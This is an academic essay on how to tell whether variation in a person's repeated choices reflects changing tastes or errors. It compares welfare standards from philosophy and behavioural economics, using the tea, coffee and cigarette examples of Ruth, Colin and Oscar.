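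In a narrow enough setting, choice data can sometimes test whether a fixed utility function can describe changing tastes. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, study people with changing tastes who plan their consumption of a single commodity. They give sufficient conditions under which naive and sophisticated planners choose the same plan and a fixed utility function can represent it. They also derive tests of this from observed choices. If a plan passes, a fixed function can represent the person's behaviour, but their tastes may still have changed.

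### When the person's values change

Dietrich and List describe a change of preference where someone else might describe a fixed function of the drink and the salient dimensions. This is partly a choice of words, since the state can always include a person's current values. A more substantial disagreement is whether it makes sense to measure the person's good by the same function throughout. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, separates three things that can change a preference: new information, a change in prior beliefs, and a change in fundamental desires. If Ruth stops drinking tea because she learns that it is stale, only her information has changed. Changes in fundamental desires are the difficult case for a fixed function.

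The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) considers both easy and difficult cases in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, and one of the easy ones is just like Ruth's. He imagines that a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end, so he should ask for chocolate. Pettigrew agrees that this involves no real change of values, because he values the pleasure of eating throughout the week and only the flavour that provides it changes. A week with lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday is therefore better for him than the reverse, although both weeks contain the same two tubs.

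Pettigrew denies that the same treatment works for Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. At present she values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and conservation work would suit her better. But police work would probably lead her to value conformity much more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose her present values give conservation 6 and police work 3, her values as a police officer would give police work 7, and conservation would leave her values unchanged. If we score each period of her life by her values at the time, police work scores 7 and conservation 6. Pettigrew thinks this way of scoring makes it too easy to justify changing one's values, because it takes almost no account of what Aneri cares about when she chooses.

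Pettigrew also describes Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows that writers lose this desire once the book is finished. Her desire would therefore be strong only before it is satisfied. Scoring each moment by the preferences she has at that moment would give her no reason to write, but he thinks it perfectly rational for her to start.

His solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, and to take a weighted average of their utilities. In Aneri's case, let w be the weight of her present self and 1 − w the weight of her later self. Conservation scores 6 whatever w is, since both selves give it 6. Police work scores 3w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 4w, which is higher than 6 only if w is below one quarter. So she may take her later tastes into account without basing the choice on them alone.

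The answer depends heavily on the weights given to a person's past, present and future selves. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that on Pettigrew's account, rationality hardly constrains these weights beyond requiring that they sum to one. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to one's present ones. This supports Fernando's wish to bind himself now to give part of his pension to charity, although he knows he will regret it after he retires. In Burri's reversed case, Fernanda would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but will later prefer charity. Under the same rule, she should commit to the portraits, but Burri thinks one could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can include that consideration, but it then offers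 little guidance until someone decides which considerations to include.

### Does a daily mood make a new self?

Pettigrew does not offer the theory for choices like Ruth's. He says it adds nothing new about everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella. In later work on nudges, he presents it as an account of big decisions that change a person's values.

Applying it carelessly to Ruth would do harm. Suppose we treat her 100 mornings as 100 selves with equal weights, 70 favouring tea and 30 coffee, and let them all vote on every drink. Tea then wins each morning by 0.7 to 0.3, the same averages as in the craving table, so Ruth again gets tea even on the 30 mornings when she favours coffee.

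The mistake in the vote is to treat Ruth's tea-morning selves as wanting tea every morning. On a tea morning, Ruth wants tea that day, but presumably not on the mornings when she will crave coffee. If we ask her on Monday what she should have on Friday, she will say that it depends on how she feels on Friday. In that case all 100 selves accept the same function of drink and craving. Aggregating them is harmless but unnecessary, because any set of weights gives the same result, which is to match the drink to the craving.

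Weights matter for Fernando because his present self opposes what his retired self will want, even after taking into account that he will want it. That kind of conflict is a better guide to whether one fixed utility function is enough than how long the change lasts. Pettigrew tells of his brother, who hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. This is funny because even a permanent new taste for broccoli would give him nothing to object to. A brief craving, however, can conflict with what a person wants at other times. Someone who has given up smoking may crave a cigarette for five minutes and have wanted all day not to act on that craving. Before treating a craving as part of a fixed utility function, it helps to ask whether the person at other times wants it satisfied when it comes.

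### Felt reward as evidence

So far we have assumed that a craving, or the pleasure of satisfying it, directly measures what the drink is worth to Ruth. On another view, felt reward is only evidence about a person's values. People do talk as if they could be wrong about their values. They say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they pursued a career because others expected it. On this view, they are using pleasure and disgust, among other evidence, to update their beliefs about what they value.

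Feelings can be misleading evidence of what a person values, but people can correct for this. Suppose someone enjoys a dish, then feels disgusted on hearing that it consists of ant larvae. The disgust might show that the person doesn't value the dish, or it might come from an inborn aversion to insects. Someone who knows about the aversion can explain the disgust by it, and so has less reason to conclude anything about the dish. Similarly, if coffee tastes horrible to Ruth while she has a cold, she will blame the cold rather than decide that she no longer likes coffee.

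One objection is that people may have no underlying values for their feelings to be evidence of. A person who tries a new food and finds it disappointing has learned about the food, and it seems odd to ask whether they had always disliked it. Likewise, a teenager who gives up a grand ideal may have changed their values rather than discovered what they were all along. Defenders reply only that people reason as though they had underlying values to learn about, and they treat whether such values exist as a separate question.

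Food is an awkward example for both sides because what people want to eat changes so often. Someone who wants one food today and another tomorrow may have preferences that change arbitrarily, or may have one constant concern that different foods serve as circumstances change. A critic who insists that values change need not count every such variation as a change of values. A lasting shift in what someone likes may count, but being less inclined to eat the same food at dinner as at lunch does not. The critic agrees with Pettigrew about ice cream here, and both would treat Ruth's moods as part of the state.

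Learning which drink she likes may explain Ruth's varying choices during her first few weeks at a new drinks machine, but it is unlikely to explain a pattern that lasts for years. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, considers people who know all the objective features of goods but may have to learn from experience how much they value them. It cites research by Kahneman and Snell, who found that people predict their enjoyment of familiar, immediate experiences fairly well, and by Loewenstein and Adler, who found that people fail to predict changes in their own tastes. A morning drink is very familiar and immediate, so Ruth can probably predict how much she will enjoy it. And if she were still learning about a constant value for each drink, her choices should settle on one drink as she gathered evidence, but her 70/30 split is stable.

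The evidence view also reopens the question about Ruth and Colin. Someone may love singing but find it pointless when ill. Perhaps illness distorts their feelings and singing is as valuable as ever, or perhaps they value singing only when healthy. Both descriptions fit everything the person has felt. Defenders of the view accept that some uncertainty may remain even with all the evidence. They compare it to estimating a gas's temperature from the speeds of its particles, where a statistical model can leave some doubt even after everything has been measured. That doubt is tiny, but the doubt about the singer leaves open whether a day of illness without singing is a loss. Similarly, Ruth's coffee mornings may reveal what she values or may be passing distortions of it.

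## Decide which preferences count towards a person's good

Whether coffee on a coffee morning is good for Ruth depends partly on which of her preferences count. Theories that tie a person's good to satisfied preferences disagree about this, and they disagree most about cases unlike hers or Colin's. Suppose their colleague Oscar is trying to give up smoking. A friend offers him a cigarette every morning, and he refuses on 70 days out of 100, so his choices have the same 70/30 split as theirs. On the other 30 days he has a strong craving and accepts, although he decided at breakfast not to smoke and will regret it by lunchtime.

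Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, so smoking could be bad for Oscar even if he had no wish to stop. On desire-fulfilment theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. The preference-satisfaction view is a desire-fulfilment theory, and its several versions differ in which desires they count.

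### What the person wants at the time

The simplest version counts whatever the person wants at the moment of choosing. Ruth wants coffee on her coffee mornings, so coffee is better for her then. Colin wants tea even as he presses the coffee button, so the coffee he gets is worse for him. We can say this about Colin only if we distinguish desires from choices. Economists have often inferred preferences from choices, and on a strict version of that approach Colin preferred coffee 30 times, because nobody can choose what they do not prefer.

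When his friend holds out the packet, Oscar wants the cigarette and also wants to stay off cigarettes. If the stronger desire determines what is good for him, smoking is better for him on all 30 days, provided that the craving is strong enough. An hour later, when he can no longer refuse the cigarette, the same theory implies that not smoking would have been better for him.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss a stricter definition of preference, by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. On this definition, people prefer x to y if they rank x above y after thinking about everything they consider relevant to how much they value the two. A slip does not qualify because it is not a ranking. Ruth's wish for coffee qualifies if she ranks coffee first that morning after thinking about everything she considers relevant, including how she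 feels. Oscar may crave the cigarette intensely and still rank it below abstaining, in which case he smokes against his preference.

Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, but he does not think wellbeing consists in satisfying them. The evidence is usually good, because people mostly form preferences with sensible beliefs about what will benefit them. It is weaker when false beliefs, inattention or addiction have influenced the preference. On this view, Ruth's passing wish for coffee needs no special defence, because she is a reliable judge of what she will enjoy in the next ten minutes.

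### What the person would want with better information

Many desire theorists correct a person's desires before counting them. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who keeps choosing inferior snacks over mince pie because she doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. Nobody would take those choices as a sign that the pie is worse for her.

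The economist John Harsanyi called the preferences that appear in someone's behaviour *manifest*. He called a preference *true* if the person would have it when they knew all the relevant facts, had reasoned carefully, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

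If Ruth chose coffee one morning because she wrongly believed the tea was stale, learning the truth would change her mind. But her ordinary coffee mornings don't rest on a false belief. She knows how both drinks taste and what caffeine does to her, and she would still want the coffee if someone told her all of it again. If Colin has confused the two buttons, a label will correct his false belief. A label won't help if his finger slips, but an informed Colin would still want tea, so the theory correctly treats his coffee as a mistake in both cases.

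Oscar already knows what smoking does, and hearing it again may not weaken the craving. Harsanyi's definition also requires a suitable state of mind, so it can still exclude the craving. But that requirement has little to do with information, and somebody has to decide which states of mind are suitable. If a craving disqualifies Oscar's desire for a cigarette, tiredness might disqualify Ruth's desire for coffee after a bad night, even though the coffee is worth having because she is tired.

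The preferences a person would have with ideal information count towards their good only if they grow out of what the person actually cares about. Thoma points out that someone who already had all publicly available information might no longer want to read or learn, but this is no evidence about whether reading is good for someone who doesn't know everything.

Brandt saw a separate difficulty in desires that change over time. If someone wants a thing on one day and its opposite on another, and would keep both desires after learning the facts, it is unclear what it would mean to satisfy that person's desires as fully as possible. Ruth largely avoids this problem because her desires concern different mornings, so all of them can be satisfied. Oscar has the problem because his conflicting desires concern the same cigarette, so they can't all be satisfied.

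### Adding up desires or ranking whole lives

A *summative* theory deals with conflicting desires by adding them up. Each fulfilled desire makes a life better and each frustrated one makes it worse, in proportion to its strength. The sum is simple on mornings when Ruth wants coffee, because coffee then fulfils a desire and frustrates none.

For Oscar, the sum depends on whether it matters how long a desire lasts, which desire theorists have not settled. Suppose his craving has strength 5 and lasts ten minutes, while his wish not to smoke that day has strength 2 and lasts for the 16 hours he is awake. If only strength counts, smoking scores higher, 5 to 2. If we multiply strength by minutes, abstaining scores higher, 1,920 to 50.

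Parfit describes a case in which adding up fulfilled desires leads to a stranger result. Someone gives you a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug. It brings no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. Over 40 years you would have about 14,600 strong desires and fulfil them all. A summative theory implies that this makes your life much better, yet most people would refuse the gift.

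A *global* theory avoids this by counting only preferences about your life as a whole, or a substantial part of it considered as a whole. You can prefer a life without the addiction even though it contains fewer fulfilled desires. Oscar's wish to be a non-smoker is global but his craving is not, so on this theory the cigarette is bad for him however strong the craving.

This works less well for Ruth, whose preferences about her life as a whole don't cover Tuesday's coffee. If only global preferences count, her coffee matters because of a more general preference, such as one for a life in which she can have the drink she fancies. Many people would endorse that preference if asked. But suppose Ruth wished she were someone who drank only tea. A global theory would then treat her 30 coffees much as it treats Oscar's cigarettes. That may be right if the wish is central to how she wants to live,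 but it seems excessive if she has merely thought it would be nice to be so consistent.

### Reconstructing a latent preference

Economists who study actual behaviour have a more practical reason to look for the preferences behind people's choices, which is that choices often vary with circumstances that seem irrelevant to people's good. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups would go home with either a mug or some money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is mistaken.

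A common response is to look for a *latent preference*, the preference a person is supposed to have beneath errors and influences on choice. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the search for what people would have chosen under these conditions *preference purification*.

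Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a statistical version. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor first fits a model of how people actually choose, with parameters for exaggerated fear of losses and distorted probabilities. The doctor then replaces those parameters with the values an ideally rational chooser would have, keeps the patient's estimated utilities, and picks the treatment with the highest score.

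We could purify Ruth's record in the same way, by estimating v and ε, keeping v, and setting ε to zero. She would then get tea every morning, which leaves her 0.357 a day worse off if ε is taste. The procedure doesn't test whether ε is an error, so it works for Colin only because his ε is one.

Purifying the same person's preferences in another way can even favour coffee. In a model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, a rational consumer gives each attribute of a product a constant weight, while an actual consumer gives too much weight to whichever attributes stand out. In the earlier example based on Dietrich and List's model, tea scores higher on taste alone, but coffee scores higher, by 5 to 4, once stimulation also counts. If Ruth's true weights are constant and equal, coffee is always better for her, and her 70 choices of tea are mistakes. Dietrich and List would instead attribute those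 choices to changes in her preferences.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, state the assumptions behind such disagreements as axioms. They define a *context* as a feature of the situation that influences choice but is irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the order of the options, the weather or the person's mood. *Consumer sovereignty* means that whatever the person chooses in a context is best for them in that context. *Normative context-independence* means that the same ranking of options is right in every context. The two axioms conflict if context affects choice and otherwise agree.

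Neither axiom distinguishes Ruth's case from Colin's. If her mood and his distraction are both contexts, consumer sovereignty implies that coffee is good for both of them, and normative context-independence implies that each has one best drink, the same every morning. To treat them differently, the theorist has to classify mood as relevant to welfare and distraction as irrelevant. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev stress that this classification is the theorist's own and that the person might not accept it.

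Sometimes a mood is relevant to one choice and not to another. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose snacks that would arrive a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than workers who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. Today's hunger is a good reason to want a chocolate bar now, but a poor reason to choose one for next week. Ruth's mood is a good reason for her choice of coffee because the coffee arrives while she is still in that mood.

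### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to how purification models a person. Purification assumes that an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell, and that the person's choices go wrong because of poor attention, limited cognition or a weak will in the shell. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, but nobody explains how the inner agent comes to have consistent preferences.

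A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why reflective thinking should be able to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

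They also offer a thought experiment. Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe but has perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. His choice may still depend on where the food is. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but if these facts and his own values don't determine which is better overall, more intelligence won't settle it. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by following that feeling.

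If rationality required a settled preference between every two options, SuperReasoner would have to adopt one for each pair, arbitrarily if necessary. But an imaginary person's arbitrary preference is hardly one that Joe already has, and a cafeteria manager has no way to find out what it would be.

The objection works well against the claim that every inconsistency hides a consistent preference, but it allows that people make mistakes, and Infante and colleagues accept some clear cases. When two firms sell identical electricity, customers who choose the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing have presumably made a mistake. Colin's case is almost as clear once we know about the slip. A SuperReasoner version of him would press the right button every time because the actual Colin wants tea, and we can explain this without an elaborate inner agent.

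Ruth's case doesn't depend on the strongest form of the objection either. With perfect attention and self-control, she would still fancy coffee on the same 30 mornings. Correcting her errors therefore wouldn't remove the variation unless we also required her to rank her options the same way every morning. Joe's variation is more puzzling than hers, because a cake's position doesn't affect how it tastes, while her mood affects how much she will enjoy the coffee.

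Infante and colleagues are more sympathetic to two-part models of the mind for drug users who keep trying and failing to quit. Oscar fits that description, so the latent-preference approach may suit him better than it suits Joe. Complete self-control would presumably keep him from smoking, but this already assumes that his resolution at breakfast, not his craving, expresses what he really wants.

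### Deferring to choices that don't vary

Economists who want to respect people's own judgement could give up on complete rankings. In a method proposed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, an economist records what someone chooses from each set of options under various *ancillary conditions*, such as the placement of food on a counter. After discarding any choices that are clearly mistakes, the economist ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the economist leaves the two unranked.

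Thoma defends this method against the inner-agent objection. She poses a dilemma for latent preferences. If they are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what someone would prefer in ideal conditions, they may not reflect what the person cares about now. Building on later work by Bernheim, she instead treats desires about features of the options as more basic than preferences between the options. A customer wants snacks that are tasty, healthy and cheap, and forms a preference by working out which snack best satisfies those desires. The customer can get this wrong by their own standards. But often the desires are too vague to determine a single right answer, so several choices are permissible.

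On this interpretation, if someone never rejects one option in favour of another, the first probably serves their desires better. When their choices vary, the economist admits that the ranking is indeterminate, or at least unknown. Thoma thinks overriding a choice should require strong evidence. Bernheim allows it only if the chooser misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen differently.

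This caution can leave many options unranked when choice is stochastic. Ruth sometimes takes tea and sometimes coffee, so the method doesn't rank them and gives no reason to object if the office removes the coffee. Even a strong preference may not produce a ranking. Someone with only a 1% chance of choosing coffee each morning has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 days. After one coffee that nobody can show to be a mistake, the method no longer ranks tea above coffee. Under the logit rule every option has some chance of being chosen, so a longer record tends to produce fewer rankings.

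We can fix this for Ruth by describing the options more finely. If "coffee on a coffee morning" and "coffee on a tea morning" are different options, she always chooses the drink that suits her mood, and the method ranks it first. As with state-dependent utility, we need evidence of her mood other than the choice itself. Otherwise, the same fix would let us count Colin's slips as preferences.

Economists can discard Colin's slips only if they have evidence of them, such as his annoyance when the coffee starts to pour. For Oscar, the result depends on which version of the method they use. Bernheim and Rangel originally allowed economists to discard choices made in conditions that impair a person's ability to carry out a desired course of action, and a craving may well do that. Bernheim's later test would keep Oscar's choice, because he understands what a cigarette is. The method then can't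 rank smoking against abstaining.

Thoma raises a doubt about her own proposal because it permits *means paternalism*, which is overriding people's choice of means to serve their ends. If we respect people's judgements about what is good for them even when they are wrong, it is not clear why we shouldn't also respect their mistaken judgements about how to get it. This doubt barely applies to Colin, who never judged that the coffee button was the way to get tea. It applies more to the vegetarian and the mince pie, though telling her the missing fact would help her without taking away her choice.

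### Valuing the menu instead of the choice

Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, has a more radical proposal. As Thoma describes it, his *opportunity criterion* ranks menus rather than drinks, and counts a person as better off whenever their menu gains an option and loses none. Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a planner who acts on their behalf, and argues that each citizen can see an interest in having more opportunity. He doesn't need an account of their latent preferences, and he doesn't need their choices to be consistent.

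The criterion gives a sensible result for Ruth, since removing coffee shrinks her menu and so counts as making her worse off. It also avoids the log-sum's problem with duplicates, as long as we list drinks and not buttons, because a second tea button adds no new drink. But it gives no answer if the office replaces coffee with hot chocolate, because neither menu contains the other. It also doesn't measure how much Ruth loses, or distinguish a menu that lacks her favourite drink from one that lacks something she never drinks.

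The opportunity criterion counts the disappearance of coffee as a loss to Colin, which is hard to accept as a judgement about his welfare, because he gains 0.254 a morning under the error formula. It also counts the friend's offer of a cigarette as a benefit to Oscar, who may wish the friend would stop. Sugden can reply that people are responsible for their own choices over time, including those they later regret, and that it is not for an economist to decide which of Oscar's desires represents him.

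That reply is more convincing as a view about how institutions should treat people than about what makes their lives go well. Thoma separates the two questions. An economist may defer to people's choices out of respect for their autonomy while admitting that they could be wrong about their own good. Someone who accepts the opportunity criterion can therefore still ask whether the cigarette was good for Oscar, but will need another standard to answer. Thoma also concludes that Sugden's criticisms of latent preference don't rule out ranking the options themselves, because those criticisms don't defeat Bernheim and Rangel's method.

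### Can a model without a fixed standard judge a choice?

A different objection is that changing preferences can't serve as a standard of welfare at all. Monroe argues in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics* (thesis, University of Cape Town, 2018) that random-preference models can't be used to make coherent statements about welfare, while models of error can.

Monroe imagines an experimenter who offers to sell a lottery ticket for 55.50 and then offers to buy it back for 54.50. The ticket pays 10 or 100 with equal probability, so it is worth 55 on average. Amy's attitude to risk changes from one choice to the next, and so does the value she puts on the ticket. Beth always values it at 55, but noise affects her comparisons. Cate also always values it at 55, but she often chooses at random. Monroe sets the numbers so that each of them buys the ticket with probability 0.408 and, if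 she has bought it, sells it back with probability 0.408. Each of them therefore loses 1 to the experimenter, in return for nothing, with probability 0.408 × 0.408, or about 0.167.

Each trade is a mistake that costs 0.50 by the fixed valuation that Beth and Cate share. But Amy buys only when the ticket is worth more than 55.50 to her and sells only when it is worth less than 54.50. Suppose she values it at 57 when she buys and at 53 when she sells. If we score each trade by her preferences at the time, she gains 1.50 from each. The model implies that she is 3 better off, although she is 1 poorer and has no ticket.

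Monroe considers this unacceptable, because a theory of welfare should not imply that people are better off when they have lost money and got nothing in return. Monroe also asks whether people would correct their choices, and finds that the random-preference model doesn't provide a way to identify which of Amy's choices she should correct. Monroe concludes that economists should not use such models for choices between lotteries, even where they fit the data better, though they might be useful in other settings.

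The lack of a fixed standard does not show that Amy makes no mistakes. The model contains no errors because the modeller left them out, and Beth, whose choices are full of errors, produces the same pattern of trades. The error models have the opposite bias. They count every departure from a fixed valuation as a mistake, which would include all 30 of Ruth's coffees. Monroe's argument shows that these models give a definite answer, and that for the lottery ticket this answer agrees with common sense, but not that the answer is right whenever choices vary.

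We can identify Amy's loss with the random-preference model if we judge the outcome instead of adding up the trades. Whatever her attitude to risk, she prefers more money to less, so all of her possible preferences rank making no trades above making both and ending up 1 poorer. We found an apparent gain of 3 because we credited her with the value of a ticket that she gave up before it could pay anything. Judging the outcome doesn't show which trade was the mistake, and perhaps neither was a mistake by itself.

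The same test separates harmless variation from the harmful kind. If Ruth paid 10 cents to swap her tea for coffee and another 10 cents to swap it back before drinking either, she would have the same tea and 20 cents less, which she wouldn't prefer in any mood. But when she takes coffee on Tuesday and tea on Wednesday, she drinks the coffee in between and loses nothing by switching. Oscar can fall into a trap like Amy's if he buys a packet whenever he has a craving and throws it away unopened when the craving passes. Each time, he loses the price without smoking, which is worse than keeping the money by the standards of both his resolution and his craving.

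Stable preferences don't guarantee that people will avoid bad trades either. Monroe mentions a Shel Silverstein poem in which a boy loses 95 cents because he consistently prefers more coins to fewer. He happily trades a dollar for two quarters, the quarters for three dimes, the dimes for four nickels and the nickels for five pennies.

A model must include both slips and changing tastes if it is to detect the first and respect the second. Suppose someone wants tea on 150 mornings out of 200 and coffee on the other 50, and presses the wrong button one time in ten whichever they want. They will drink tea on 135 + 5 = 140 mornings and coffee on 45 + 15 = 60, which is the familiar 70/30 record. The person wanted 45 of the 60 coffees, and the other 15 were slips, as were 5 of the teas. This standard is coherent, since a drink is a mistake when it differs from what the person wanted that morning.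 Free choice gives this person what they want on 180 mornings and tea every day does so on only 150, so it would be wrong to remove the coffee despite the slips. Monroe also considers a mixed model and rejects it because some of the losses still count as gains, but judging outcomes deals with that problem here too. However, the division of the coffees into 45 wanted and 15 slips can't be worked out from the record.

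### Where the standards disagree

The table assumes that we know why each person chose as they did.

| Standard | Ruth's passing wish for coffee | Colin's slip | Oscar's craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present desires | Coffee is better | Tea is better | Smoking is better if the craving is stronger |
| Informed desires | Coffee is better | Tea is better | Depends on whether a craving is a suitable state of mind |
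| Sum of desires | Coffee is better | Tea is better | Depends on whether duration counts |
| Global preferences | Coffee is better if she wants a life in which she follows such wishes | Tea is better if he wants a life in which he gets the drink he wants | Not smoking is better |
| Latent preference | One drink is best every morning, if mood counts as context | Tea is better | Not smoking is better, if self-control means keeping his resolution |
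| Unambiguous choice | No ranking, unless her mood is part of the option | Tea is better | No ranking, unless the craving disqualifies the choice |
| Opportunity | Keep coffee on the menu | Keep coffee on the menu | Keep the cigarette on offer |

Colin's case causes little disagreement. Once we know that he made a slip, every standard can favour tea except the opportunity criterion, which isn't meant to rank drinks.

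The disagreement about Ruth is mostly about how to describe her options. Standards based on latent preference and unambiguous choice also favour coffee on the mornings she wants it, provided the economist includes her mood in the description. They oppose coffee, or fail to support it, only when the economist treats it as the same option whatever her mood. A global preference for drinking only tea would still count against coffee, but few people have one.

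A finer description doesn't settle Oscar's case, because a cigarette during a craving is exactly what he has resolved to refuse. The standards differ on which of his two desires should override the other, so an adviser who counts present desires and one who counts global preferences could agree on every fact about him and still give him opposite advice.

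## Find out why the person's choices vary

Knowing why a person's choices vary would settle most of the disagreement about Ruth and Colin, though not about Oscar. Choices can vary for reasons other than taste and error, and most of the possible reasons leave evidence besides the 70/30 split.

| Cause | Sign to look for | Does the variation serve the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tastes | Choices follow a mood or need that we can observe separately | Yes |
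| Satiation | Recent choices predict the next one | Yes |
| New information | A lasting change after the person learns something | Yes, though earlier choices may have been mistakes |
| Slips | The same rate whatever the options are, and quick regret | No |
| Misjudged values | More variation when the options are close in value | No, but each mistake usually costs little |
| Shifting attention | Choices follow the display, or whichever feature stands out | Only if that feature matters more on that occasion |
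| Deliberate mixing | Different answers to a question the person knows is the same, or payment for a coin flip | Yes if the person values the mixture, no if they have misunderstood the odds |
| Near-indifference | A small improvement to either option settles the choice | Neither helps nor harms much |
| Inability to compare | A small improvement does not settle the choice | Unclear, because neither option ranks higher |
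| Experimentation | The person tries lower-ranked options less often | Only through what the person learns |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and people don't always know which. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) note that stochastic choice can be conscious or unconscious, so Ruth's explanation is useful evidence but may be wrong.

### What the order of the choices shows

The 70% frequency leaves out the order of the choices. If Ruth's 30 coffees fell on random mornings, about 9 of them would come the day after another coffee. Suppose none did. Chance alone would produce this about once in 300,000 times, so we could be confident that coffee on one day makes her avoid it on the next. This is *satiation*, a temporary loss of appetite for something one has just had. We would then predict coffee on none of the mornings after a coffee and about 43% of the mornings after a tea, although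 the overall share is still 30%.

Satiation favours the welfare reading, since the drink Ruth has not just had really is better for her. It also makes averages misleading. Suppose tea is worth 10 to her on the morning after a coffee, 9 on the next morning, and 5 on each morning after that until she has coffee again, while coffee is always worth 6. Her best plan is to repeat tea, tea, coffee, which averages 8.33. Tea averages 9.5 on the mornings she drinks it, so an adviser might expect her to get that much from tea every day. But daily tea would soon be worth only 5 to her, less than daily coffee, because she would no longer have the coffees that kept tea enjoyable.

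Moods that last for several days produce the opposite pattern. If Ruth wants coffee during cold spells or after a run of bad nights, her coffees will come in clusters. New information usually causes a lasting change, as when she learns that the office has switched to a worse tea. Slips should follow no pattern unless Colin's distractions come in spells. His coffees would then cluster as hers do, and we would need to know what happened during those spells.

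### Planning more variety than one wants

People's plans are a poor guide to how much satiation they will feel. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson found in 1990 that people who choose several days' snacks in advance pick a more varied set than people who choose each snack on the day. In 1995, Daniel Read and George Loewenstein called this a *diversification bias* and suggested, as one explanation, that people who plan ahead imagine the occasions as closer together than they will be. People would tire of a snack if they ate it three times in an hour, but a week is long enough for their appetite for it to return.

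This kind of planning could often leave Ruth with a drink she doesn't crave. Suppose she has to order five days of drinks on Sunday, before she knows her moods, and orders three teas and two coffees for variety. If she craves tea on 70% of days and coffee on the rest, the order will match her craving on an average of 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.7 days. Five teas would match on an average of 3.5 days, and choosing each morning would match on all 5. A varied order is therefore weak evidence that she will want variety when the drinks arrive. Varied choices made each morning are better evidence, because she makes them while she can feel what she wants.

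### Slips and close decisions

Most experiments on repeated choice use lotteries, because the experimenter can offer exactly the same prizes and odds each time. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used them in 1951 to try to measure individual people's utility functions. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, report that early attempts like theirs found a lot of noise in people's answers. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, credits Mosteller and Nogee with first noticing a pattern in this noise: people accept a bet more often the more it is worth to them.

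In 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme modelled choices between lotteries by giving each lottery a true value for the person and adding a random error that averages zero. This assumes that everyone is like Colin.

We can learn more about slips from questions with an obvious answer. In an experiment reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), 80 students in Los Angeles chose between lotteries in ten pairs. They faced each pair three times, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. In three of the pairs, one lottery was better on any sensible view, such as 103 tokens for certain against 98 for certain. Only 5 of the 80 students ever changed their answer on such a pair, and a slip rate of about 0.7% per answer would be enough to produce that.

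By this measure, Colin's 30% slip rate is extraordinarily high for someone who can see what he is pressing. His case would be more believable if the machine had a misleading label. A slip rate like his should also produce some absurd choices. If he sometimes pressed the button for cold water with milk, we would have good reason to suspect that some of his coffees were mistakes too.

Variation was much more common when neither lottery was clearly better. In one such pair, one lottery gave an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens, and the other gave equal chances of 32, 45, 45 and 56 tokens, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. On each of the four pairs like this, between 39% and 51% of the students gave different answers to the same question, and 90% did so at least once in the experiment.

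People may compare values imprecisely and so get close comparisons wrong more often, as they do when judging which of two lines is longer. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, call this a *strength-of-preference* effect and connect it with noise in how the brain computes values. Such errors do less harm than slips because they are most frequent when the options are nearly equal. Ruth's model also predicts more variation between close options, because if tea and coffee have similar average values for her, even a slight change of mood will reverse her choice. This pattern is therefore evidence against slips at a constant rate, but it does not favour error over taste.

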